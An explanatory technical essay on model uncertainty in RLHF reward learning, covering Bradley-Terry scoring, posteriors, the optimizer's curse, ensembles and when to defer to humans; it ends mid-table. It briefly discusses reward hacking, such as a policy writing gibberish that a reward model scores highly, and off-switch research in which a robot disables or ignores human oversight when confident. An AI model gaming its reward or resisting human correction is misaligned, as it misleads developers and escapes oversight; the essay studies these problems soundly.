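# One set of parameters or a distribution over them: model uncertainty in reward learning

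## How a reward model is learned from comparisons, and what one set of parameters leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to receive more of it. The reward is easy to define in a board game. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a news summary, but most people can read two summaries and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its scores then serve as the reward for training the policy, which is usually a language model.

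*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the method to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The survey also explains that most work trains the reward model separately from the policy because developers can then fit it with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and use it to score any number of outputs that no human has looked at.

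Outputs that nobody has looked at are hard to score. A network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and many settings of them predict the collected comparisons about equally well but disagree about new text. The standard practice is to keep one setting and treat it as the true one. The alternative is to keep a distribution over settings and use the disagreement among them to measure how far to trust a score.

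### From pairs to a score

Each item of training data consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a rater's choice between them. Collecting this data takes a lot of labour. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) cite a summarisation project that used just under 100,000 comparisons. They calculate that, at five minutes per comparison, this amounts to more than four years of full-time work.

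To turn choices into scores, developers almost always use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

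A score gap of zero gives a preference probability of 0.50, a gap of one gives 0.73 and a gap of two gives 0.88. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A raw score of 3.1 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score.

Training then adjusts the parameters, written $\theta$, to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a pair where the rater preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

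$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 0.88, 0.69 if it gave 0.50, and 2.13 if it gave 0.12. Each pair pushes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave the rater's choice, so pairs the model already ranks correctly and confidently have almost no further influence, while wrongly ranked pairs have a lot.

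To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a linear layer that maps the last internal feature vector to a single number. The pretrained part is called the backbone, and the new layer is called the head. The score comes from the final token of the response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

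### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy itself. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Left to run, this tends to go wrong. In one early language-model experiment that Gleave and Irving describe, the policy ended up writing gibberish to which the reward model gave high scores. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy's own starting point. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

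$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. Gleave and Irving object that the penalty may also limit performance, above all on tasks that look very different from the pretraining data, where a good policy has to move a long way.

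### Three settings that fit the same comparisons

A toy reward model with two parameters is enough to show what one setting leaves out. Suppose the score of an answer is

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{correctness} + w_2 \cdot \text{length}$$

and suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer beats the other by exactly one unit on both features. Careful writers produce longer answers and also get more of them right, so this is not far-fetched. The gap in score on every training pair is then $w_1 + w_2$, and any two weights that add up to two predict the raters' choice with probability 0.88.

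Suppose a new kind of pair has a correct answer that is one unit shorter than the wrong one. The gap is then $w_1 - w_2$, which differs between the settings.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Any training pair | Short correct answer preferred to long wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

We can't tell these three apart by their training loss. But a policy trained with the first learns to give correct answers, while one trained with the last learns to give long answers.

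Real reward models have the same problem with less tidy features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also treats the score as roughly a weighted sum of quality dimensions, and notes that a preference label doesn't record which dimension decided the preference. The paper reports that in mathematics tasks, a Bradley-Terry model has difficulty learning whether the answer is correct and relies on how detailed the solution looks.

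### Point estimates and posteriors

The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter setting that makes the observed choices most probable, and minimising the cross-entropy loss finds it if one exists. The toy example has no such setting because every rater chose the answer that was better on both counts. A larger sum $w_1 + w_2$ therefore always fits slightly better, and minimising the loss makes the weights grow without limit.

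A prior cures this. A prior is a probability distribution over the parameters that expresses what is plausible before any data arrives. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes very large weights improbable. Combining it with the data by Bayes' rule yields the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the comparisons have come in:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

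The peak of the posterior is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a Gaussian prior, finding it means minimising the total cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where a larger $\lambda$ means a tighter prior. Many engineers already add such a term and think of it as regularisation.

Both the maximum likelihood and the MAP estimate are point estimates: one setting of the parameters, which then stands in for all the others. Bayesian reward models keep the posterior instead, in the classification of *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models. To predict a new choice they average over it, which gives the posterior predictive probability:

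$$p(y \succ y' \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y')\big)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

With eight training pairs in the toy example and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance one on each weight, the MAP estimate is about 0.98 for each weight, close to (1, 1). It gives a probability of 0.50 that raters prefer the short correct answer. The training pairs provide information only about the sum of the weights, so the posterior for $w_1 - w_2$ is the same as the prior, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.41. The 95% posterior interval for the probability that raters prefer the short correct answer therefore runs from 0.06 to 0.94.

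Collecting more pairs of the old kind does not change that interval. Eight thousand of them would only raise the prediction on such pairs from 0.88 to above 0.999. A developer who looked only at accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source would conclude that the reward model was excellent.

### Divided raters or missing evidence

Averaging over the posterior does not improve the prediction either. If the three settings in the table are equally likely, the average probability for the short correct answer is 0.50, the same as the point estimate (1, 1) gives. Here the posterior differs from the point estimate only in the spread around that average. The average itself can differ from the point estimate's prediction in other cases. For an answer three units more correct and one unit shorter, (1, 1) gives 0.88 and the average over the three settings is 0.67.

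That spread matters because 0.50 can arise in two ways. People may be split, so that if a thousand of them judged the pair, about half would choose each answer. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the labels that more data will not remove. Or nearly everyone might agree, but the training data never covered the point. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data of the right kind would reduce.

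Given a posterior, one can compute how much there is of each. Let $Y$ be one if the rater picks the first answer and zero otherwise. Its total variance splits into two parts, in a decomposition that *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, sets out:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

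The epistemic part measures how much the predictions of the different settings vary. The aleatoric part is the coin-flip noise $p(1-p)$ averaged over the settings. For the short correct answer, the three settings give 0.097 epistemic and 0.153 aleatoric, which add up to 0.25. On the training pairs, where all three settings predict 0.88, the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is 0.105. Under the point estimate (1, 1), the whole 0.25 is attributed to the raters, because a single setting has no variation between predictions.

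The split depends on where the modeller puts the randomness. In Bradley-Terry as described here, the score is a fixed function and all the noise is in the rater's choice. Some researchers instead treat the score itself as noisy, with a mean and a variance for each response, so part of the uncertainty about a score is aleatoric too.

This distinction affects which labels are worth buying. If raters are divided over the short correct answer, buying more labels for that kind of pair is a waste. If the evidence is missing, twenty labels would very probably settle which setting is right, since the expected number of votes for the correct answer is about 18, 10 or 2, depending on the row of the table.

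### What researchers hoped to gain

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mainly at DeepMind, lists good uncertainty estimates among the things a reward model should have. The researchers expected these estimates to let the system ask during training for feedback on the most informative cases, and to let an agent in use defer to a human or act more cautiously on inputs unlike its training data. They wrote that handling unfamiliar inputs reliably would need better estimates than deep learning could then provide. They did not list uncertainty estimates as a remedy for reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the reward, although much of the later work has had that aim.

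Four years later, Gleave and Irving made the case for language models specifically. They wrote that earlier work had learned a single point estimate, ignoring that many parameter settings fit the same data. They named three things that might improve if reward learning took those other settings into account.

One aim was sample efficiency, which means reaching the same accuracy with fewer labels. Needing fewer labels could also improve their quality, because the same money would buy more careful judgements on a smaller, better-chosen set of comparisons. One summarisation project collected 60,000 comparisons, and its system learned to copy the opening sentences of the article, apparently because raters under time pressure used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

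Another was the robustness of reinforcement learning. A policy that avoids responses with uncertain scores might need a smaller KL penalty, and could then move further from its starting model where the reward model has good evidence. The third was quality control. They said less about it, but probably meant that a developer who knows which scores rest on little evidence can send those for checking. All three depend on the estimated uncertainty being large where the reward model is wrong, and their experiments with ensembles were mostly discouraging.

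### Why the single setting stayed

Developers seldom write down why they did not do something, so explaining why they still use point estimates is partly guesswork. The compute required must be a large part of the reason. Training five full reward models takes about five times the compute of training one, and all five have to score every response during reinforcement learning. The exact posterior over billions of parameters is infeasible to compute, and approximations usually cover only a small part of the network. Compute limits even the research comparison in *RewardUQ*, where the experiments go up to 32 billion parameters for the methods that only train new heads but stop at 4 billion for the two that adapt the language model itself.

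Pretrained backbones are another reason. A backbone that has already learned the language needs far fewer comparisons than a network trained from scratch, so there is less pressure to economise on labels. Ensembles built from a single backbone are also less informative, because all the members start from the same pretrained weights. Gleave and Irving conjectured that there is a trade-off, since a reward model has to stay close to its backbone to benefit from it, and members that stay close to the same backbone will resemble one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead, but this is expensive for a team that has already paid for one large model.

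Preference datasets have also grown. One series of open reward models in the *RewardUQ* experiments had trained on about 26 million preference pairs, about 260 times as many as in the summarisation set that Gleave and Irving considered substantial. The extra data plausibly reduces uncertainty on ordinary prompts. How much it helps on unusual prompts depends on whether the new pairs separate features that tended to occur together in the old ones.

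The KL penalty serves part of the same purpose without estimating uncertainty, by keeping the policy close to the kind of text the reward model has seen. But it penalizes every departure alike, whether or not the reward model has good evidence there. It is also no longer universal. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs, on tasks such as software engineering and tool use, that used no KL penalty.

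### Current practice

The point estimate is still standard at the end of 2026, though what it estimates has changed. *Gemma* (2024), the report on Google's open model, follows the textbook recipe of collecting human preference pairs, fitting a Bradley-Terry reward function to them, and running reinforcement learning against it. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) comes closest to an exception. It uses weight-averaged reward models, which are made by training several models and averaging their parameters. The result draws on more than one parameter setting, but it is a single network that doesn't preserve the disagreement among the originals.

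Since then several developers have moved from scalar reward models to generative ones, language models that write out a judgement before giving a verdict or a grade. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, cites findings that generative models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking. Some generative models still resemble scalar ones. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each response with a fixed reference, and its developers trained it on preference pairs with much the same loss as a scalar model. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained one large generative judge on human preference data and used it throughout reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, dropping scalar reward models and having the policy network act as its own judge, guided by written rubrics.

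*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reported taking the mean of separate rubric scores instead of using one overall score. This averages over criteria, but all the scores still come from one set of weights. Several verdicts sampled from one generative judge also come from one set of weights. They will vary, but not necessarily most where the training comparisons did not settle the answer.

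Where a program can check the answer, as with unit tests for code, developers increasingly do without a learned reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, says that checkable tasks removed the need for a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". A fixed checker has no learned parameters to be uncertain about. Summaries, advice and most conversation have no such checker, so a learned reward model still scores them.

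## When uncertainty about the parameters changes the right decision

A posterior takes more computation than a point estimate, which is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions. It doesn't in the simplest setting, where a developer wants the highest expected reward and can get no more labels. The best policy then depends only on the average reward over the posterior, not on the spread around that average.

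### Why the average is often enough

Write $\bar r(x,y)$ for the reward averaged over the posterior. The expected reward of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of its possible responses, and the weights are the policy's own probabilities. Averaging over the parameters therefore passes straight through the sum. The KL penalty doesn't contain the reward parameters at all, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\bar r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

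This holds for every policy, so the same policy maximises both sides. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) restates the known solution of the KL-penalised problem: $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\bar r(x,y)/\beta}$. A narrow posterior and a wide one with the same mean therefore lead to the same policy.

Ramachandran and Amir proved a version of this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for agents that act over many steps and infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. For a fixed policy, the expected sum of future rewards is linear in the reward function. The policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward therefore also minimises the expected shortfall against the policy that is optimal for the true reward. A developer could in principle average the scores of many reward models, train one network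 to reproduce the average, and delete the original models.

But the usual point estimate is the reward at the MAP parameters, and this generally differs from the average reward. The two agree when the score is linear in the parameters and the posterior is symmetric about its peak, as with a Gaussian posterior over the weights of a linear head. In a network with hidden layers the score is not linear in the parameters. Suppose a response has an unfamiliar feature, and its score is

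$$r = 2 - 4\max(0, w)$$

where no training pair carries any information about $w$. Its posterior is then still the prior, say a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one. At the peak, $w = 0$ and the score is 2. Half of the plausible values of $w$ also give 2, but the other half give less, and the average score is 0.40. If a familiar response scores 1, the MAP estimate favours the unfamiliar one and the average favours the familiar one.

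Ramachandran and Amir add that a posterior over rewards often has several peaks, and that the mean then represents it better than the highest peak does. However, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, remark that point estimates are often close to the Bayesian mean. They were estimating how an environment behaves from counts of what followed each action, which is a much simpler model than a neural network. The distance between a point estimate and the mean in a large reward model has to be measured.

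### Paying for a label before choosing

The argument for using the average assumes that no more evidence can arrive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this assumption is important, because an agent that can still learn about its reward has a reason to consider how uncertain it is.

Suppose a response is worth +2 or −3 with equal odds, and the alternative is a safe response worth 0. The mean is −0.5, so a risk-neutral chooser takes the safe response. Suppose instead that a perfect label is available before the choice. Half the time it shows +2 and the chooser takes the risky response, and the other half it shows −3 and the chooser takes the safe one. The expected result is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$, compared with 0 without the label, so the label is worth up to 1.

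For a response with unknown value $U$ and a safe alternative worth 0, the value of perfect information is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The expected value of the information from a label is never negative. If we treat a point estimate of −0.5 as the truth, that value is exactly zero, so no label looks worth paying for.

Dearden and colleagues stress that knowledge is useful only if it changes the choice, so uncertainty alone doesn't make a label valuable. A response worth +2 or +8 with equal odds has a standard deviation of 3, against 2.5 for the earlier one, but a label on it has no value for this decision because both possible values beat the safe option's 0.

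Real labels are also imperfect. If a rater identifies the +2/−3 response correctly with probability $q$, one label is worth $2.5q - 1.5$, or zero if that is negative. A label is therefore worth 0.5 from a rater who is right 80% of the time, and 0 from one who is right 60% of the time. Two independent labels from 60% raters are worth 0.12 together, because two approvals shift the odds enough to justify taking the response. A rule that values each label separately would request neither.

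When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, its actions can gather information or close off options. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes an agent that should pursue ambitious plans but pause to get more reward information before destroying an option it may later want. Reward modelling uses this reasoning mainly to decide which comparisons to send to raters.

### The highest of many scores

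Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favor responses with high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overestimated it. Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good responses, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each score is unbiased, but the highest exceeds the true quality by about 2.5 on average.

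*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest case, three options have equal value and the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because luck then has less influence on the choice. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces the original figures for this, which were too small. With a separation of one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time.

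The remedy is to treat each score as evidence about quality and combine it with a prior. Suppose true quality varies between responses with standard deviation $\tau$, around a mean of zero, and the score adds an error with standard deviation $s$. If both are Gaussian, the posterior mean quality of a response with score $v$ is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\, v$$

This is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the prior mean and pulls noisier scores further. With $\tau = s = 1$, it halves every score. The table gives the winner's expected values, first when all responses are equally good and then when their quality varies ($\tau = 1$).

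| Responses | Winner's score, all equally good (true quality 0) | Winner's score, quality varies | Winner's true quality, quality varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Halving the third column gives the fourth, so the winner's shrunken score is right on average. This also holds beyond the Gaussian case. The chooser selects by the scores, and the posterior mean already accounts for all of them, so selecting adds no further information about quality. When all responses are equally good, $\tau$ is zero and the correct shrinkage takes every score to zero.

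Correcting the valuation doesn't always change the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, emphasises that the curse is an over-optimistic valuation and that the decision itself may be fine. If every score has the same error, shrinkage rescales them all equally and the same response still ranks first. The ranking can change when some scores are less reliable than others. With $\tau = 1$, a score of 2.0 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6, while a score of 2.6 with an error of 1 shrinks to 1.3. A developer who has only the two raw scores would pick the second response, even though its corrected score is lower.

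In the table, true quality also keeps rising with the number of responses. It can fall instead if, beyond some point, higher scores go with lower quality, for instance because the largest errors occur on strange responses. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analysed best-of-n as a case of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. They proved that as n grows, expected true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. A rise followed by a fall is what people call reward hacking.

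*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) makes the best case for continuing to use one reward model. Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons that the selected response wins, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is statistically optimal under mild conditions on the reward model and the policy. In their analysis, best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that removes this vulnerability.

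The optimizer's curse is a stronger reason to shrink scores than to keep the whole posterior. A reward averaged over a correct posterior already includes the shrinkage, and a MAP estimate with a sensible prior includes some of it. The developer needs to know the error of each score to work out how much to shrink it, but could then store only the shrunken score.

### When a bad answer costs more than a good one gains

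Averaging scores makes sense only if the score measures what the developer values. A Bradley-Terry score measures the log-odds of winning a comparison, and harm may not be proportional to those log-odds.

Suppose one response is certain to be one unit better than a baseline, and another is equally likely to be four units better or one unit worse. The risky response has the higher mean, 1.5 against 1. But if a unit of loss matters three times as much as a unit of gain, the risky response is worth only 0.5. Even a developer who cares only about win rate should prefer the safer response, which beats the baseline with probability 0.73, compared with an average of 0.63 for the risky one. In both cases the developer should average the values of the possible outcomes, which can't be calculated from a point estimate of 1.5 alone.

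Over millions of answers, the risks even out when the errors are independent. But every answer comes from a policy trained on the same reward parameters, so an error in those parameters can affect all the answers at once. Suppose a thousand answers are each worth +2 or −3, depending on one unknown weight, and the two cases are equally likely. The expected total is −500, but the actual total will be either +2,000 or −3,000.

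Some risk-averse rules need less than a full posterior. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, considers an agent that wants the highest value it can count on with, say, 90% probability. This agent can act optimally using a well-chosen set of states that contains the true one with 90% probability. It picks the action with the best worst case in that set. However, the rule doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be in the remaining 10% of cases. For example, a response worth 1 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise still guarantees 1 at the 90% level. The average over its worst 10% of outcomes is −49.5, and a developer worried about rare disasters would want to use that figure.

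*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tested a worst-case rule in a small grid world. The designer wrote a reward for maps with dirt and grass and forgot about lava, which then covered 5% of the test maps. Since the training maps had no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same training behaviour, so the posterior included rewards that penalised it heavily. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava, while one that planned for the worst plausible reward mostly avoided it in the simpler versions of the task, though less reliably when it saw the terrain only through an error-prone classifier. The researchers concede that this robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

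They also found a trap that matters for reward models. Suppose one reward model puts response A two units above B, and another puts B one unit above A. Adding a constant to all the scores of one model, harmless in Bradley-Terry, can reverse the worst-case choice:

| | A | B | Choice by worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 2 and 0. Model 2: 5 and 6 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Model 1: 7 and 5. Model 2: 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | B |

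Adding a constant to one model's scores doesn't change which response has the higher average, because it raises both averages equally. A risk-averse rule needs a reference point, such as a standard response that every model scores as zero.

Uncertainty does not by itself imply caution. Hahami and colleagues show that uncertain responses score higher under one Bayesian reading of the KL-penalised objective and lower under an adversarial reading. Using a pessimistic reward is therefore a decision about risk, and the posterior only determines which responses it penalises.

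### Declining to choose

A system may also be able to abstain or pass the decision to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* models this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human approve or stop it. If the human approves the action exactly when its value $U$ is positive, deferring yields $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never worse than the robot's best choice on its own. For the +2/−3 response, deferring yields 1, the same as getting a perfect label. If taking up the human's time lowers utility by more than 1, the robot should still decide alone.

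The paper models people as more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. With moderate noise, a reviewer might approve the +2 response with probability 0.88 and the −3 response with probability 0.05, which makes deferring worth 0.81. If more noise changes these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.43, deferring is worth −0.09, and rejecting the response outright is better. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

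A point estimate gives a very different answer. If the robot treats −0.5 as the true value, the moderately noisy reviewer can only do harm, by sometimes approving the response, and deferring appears to be worth −0.19. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds more generally that when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

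Developers of reward models face a milder version of this problem. With a single reward model, they can still send close calls to a reviewer, because identifying a predicted preference near 0.50 doesn't require a posterior. But they will miss cases where that model's parameters give a confident prediction and other plausible parameters give a different one. They will also send cases where people are divided and another opinion won't settle the question.

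### When the prior is wrong

All of these gains come from calculations that treat the posterior as correct. Simeone likewise says that the expected value computed by the Bayesian approach is reliable only if the prior and the family of models are valid.

Shrinkage is inaccurate when the prior is wrong. In the example with 100 responses of varying quality, the winner's score averages 3.55 and its true quality 1.77. A developer who thinks quality varies twice as much as it does shrinks the score only to 2.84 and still overrates the winner by 1.06. One who thinks quality varies half as much as it does shrinks the score to 0.71 and underrates the winner by the same amount. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends the Bayesian remedy, objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Hierarchical models partly address this by estimating the spread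 of true quality from the scores themselves, but the developer then has to know how large the errors in the scores are.

The difficulty is worse where the comparisons contain no evidence. In the toy reward model with weights on correctness and length, the wide interval for the short correct answer, from 0.06 to 0.94, came entirely from a prior with variance one. With a prior variance of 0.01, the same data would give an interval from 0.43 to 0.57, and the developer would conclude that raters were evenly divided. For a neural network, people usually choose a Gaussian prior over the weights for convenience, and it is hard to say what that prior implies about scores on unfamiliar text.

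Sometimes no single prior is defensible. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) uses a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%, and shows that maximising expected utility then does not determine the best decisions. If the +2/−3 response has that range of probabilities of being good, its expected value lies between −1.6 and +0.5, so the range doesn't determine whether to take it, though a worst-case rule rejects it. Simeone describes how to build such ranges from data without a prior, but narrow ranges require many labels. Even 100 labels on one pair of responses give the preference probability only to within about 0.15, at 95% confidence. Preference datasets rarely contain more than a few labels per pair, so a developer needs some model to apply evidence from one pair to another.

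### When every parameter setting is wrong

A posterior covers only the reward functions that the model can represent. Suppose raters strongly dislike invented citations, but the model has no feature that distinguishes invented citations from real ones. Every parameter setting then gives the two kinds of response the same score, so the calculated value of a label is zero, and the posterior provides no reason to shrink the score or defer. More comparisons only narrow the posterior around the best of the wrong settings.

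*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studied this in a model of a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. A robot that lacked relevant features deferred less than it should have, while one with extra, irrelevant features deferred more. The paper concludes that it is safer to err towards a richer model, even though this leads to some unnecessary deference. *Inverse Reward Design* has similar limits. Its prior has to include something close to the true reward, and the researchers note that a linear reward probably couldn't express the right preferences if the robot saw terrain only as colour values.

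Good performance on held-out data is weak protection against a model's errors, because optimisation moves the policy away from that data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that optimising against even a highly accurate model can systematically exploit its errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that all but two of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* estimated a policy's benefit from a model fitted to data. The winner's curse makes such estimates too optimistic. Common defences of the method included the model's accuracy, stability and calibration.

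Detecting a missing feature therefore requires evidence from outside the posterior. *Should Robots be Obedient?* proposes one test. A robot that fits its reward by maximum likelihood should nearly always follow a person's first order, so a robot that would disobey that order probably lacks a feature. A comparable test for a reward model is to collect new human comparisons of the trained policy's current responses, including pairs that every parameter setting ranks the same way.

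## Training several reward models and measuring their disagreement

An ensemble is the most common substitute for the exact posterior, which is infeasible to compute for a large network. The developer trains several reward models, called members, on the same comparisons and treats each member's parameters as one plausible setting.

For $K$ members, *RewardUQ* takes the mean score as the reward and the standard deviation across members as the uncertainty:

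$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

Ensembles commonly have five full-sized members, which is enough for a useful average but gives only a rough measure of spread. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from five members is typically off by about a third, compared with 16% for 20 members and 7% for 100.

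### Where the members' differences come from

Changing the random seed is the easiest way to get a different member. The seed sets the starting weights of the new head and the order of the comparisons during training. Some developers also bootstrap the data, training each member on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct comparisons, some of them more than once. Giving the comparisons random weights has much the same effect. Members can also have separate adapters, which are small sets of changes to the backbone, or separate backbones pretrained from different seeds.

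The toy reward model with weights on correctness and length shows why the choice matters. In every training pair the preferred answer was one unit better on both features, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount and leaves $w_1 - w_2$ unchanged. If the starting weights are random draws with variance one, this difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 across members, the same as under the posterior. Five members might finish with differences of −1.6, −0.4, 0.3, 1.1 and 2.1. They would agree about the training pairs, but the probability they assign to raters preferring the short correct answer would range from 0.17 to 0.89.

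Varying only the data would not have revealed this. Members with the same starting weights finish with the same $w_1 - w_2$ whatever the order of the pairs, and bootstrapping doesn't help because every resample contains only pairs of the old kind. (Bootstrapping is better at revealing scores that depend on a few particular comparisons.) An ordinary weight penalty also hides the problem, because it pulls $w_1 - w_2$ towards zero in every member until they all give a probability of 0.50. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises each head's distance from its own starting weights instead of from zero. The remaining spread then depends on the scale of the starting weights, which engineers usually choose to make training run smoothly, not to express a belief about raters.

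### Giving every member the same zero

The reward models need a common zero point before their disagreement is measured, because Bradley-Terry training determines each model's scores for a prompt $x$ only up to a constant $C(x)$, which can differ between models. Suppose one model scores two responses 7 and 5, and another scores them 0 and −2. Both put the first response 2 points above the second, yet the standard deviation of the first response's score is 4.95. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that such constants make the median and the minimum meaningless. They make the standard deviation meaningless too.

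Their remedy is to add a small penalty to the loss on each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r_k(x,y^+) + r_k(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

with $\eta = 0.01$. The first term depends only on the gap and the penalty only on the sum, so training can shift both scores until they lie symmetrically around zero, without changing the gap. Both members in the example would then score the responses 1 and −1, with no spread at all. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that practitioners often overlook it.

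The penalty acts only on the training prompts, so on a new prompt the constants may differ again and inflate the disagreement. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, checked for this with ten heads on one backbone. The variance of the heads' scores for each preferred response averaged more than 4 on each of four benchmark sets. The variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, where any constant cancels, was also large, so the heads did disagree about the responses themselves.

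### Copies, adapters and heads

The cost of an ensemble depends on how much of the network its members share.

| Members | Storage for each extra member | Backbone passes per response | What can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained copies | A whole network, and the cost of pretraining it | $K$ | Everything the network learned |
| Fine-tuned copies of one backbone | A whole network | $K$ | Changes made in fine-tuning |
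| LoRA adapters | Around 1% of a network | $K$ | Restricted changes in each layer |
| Heads on a shared backbone | Thousands to a few million numbers | 1 | How the head combines the features |

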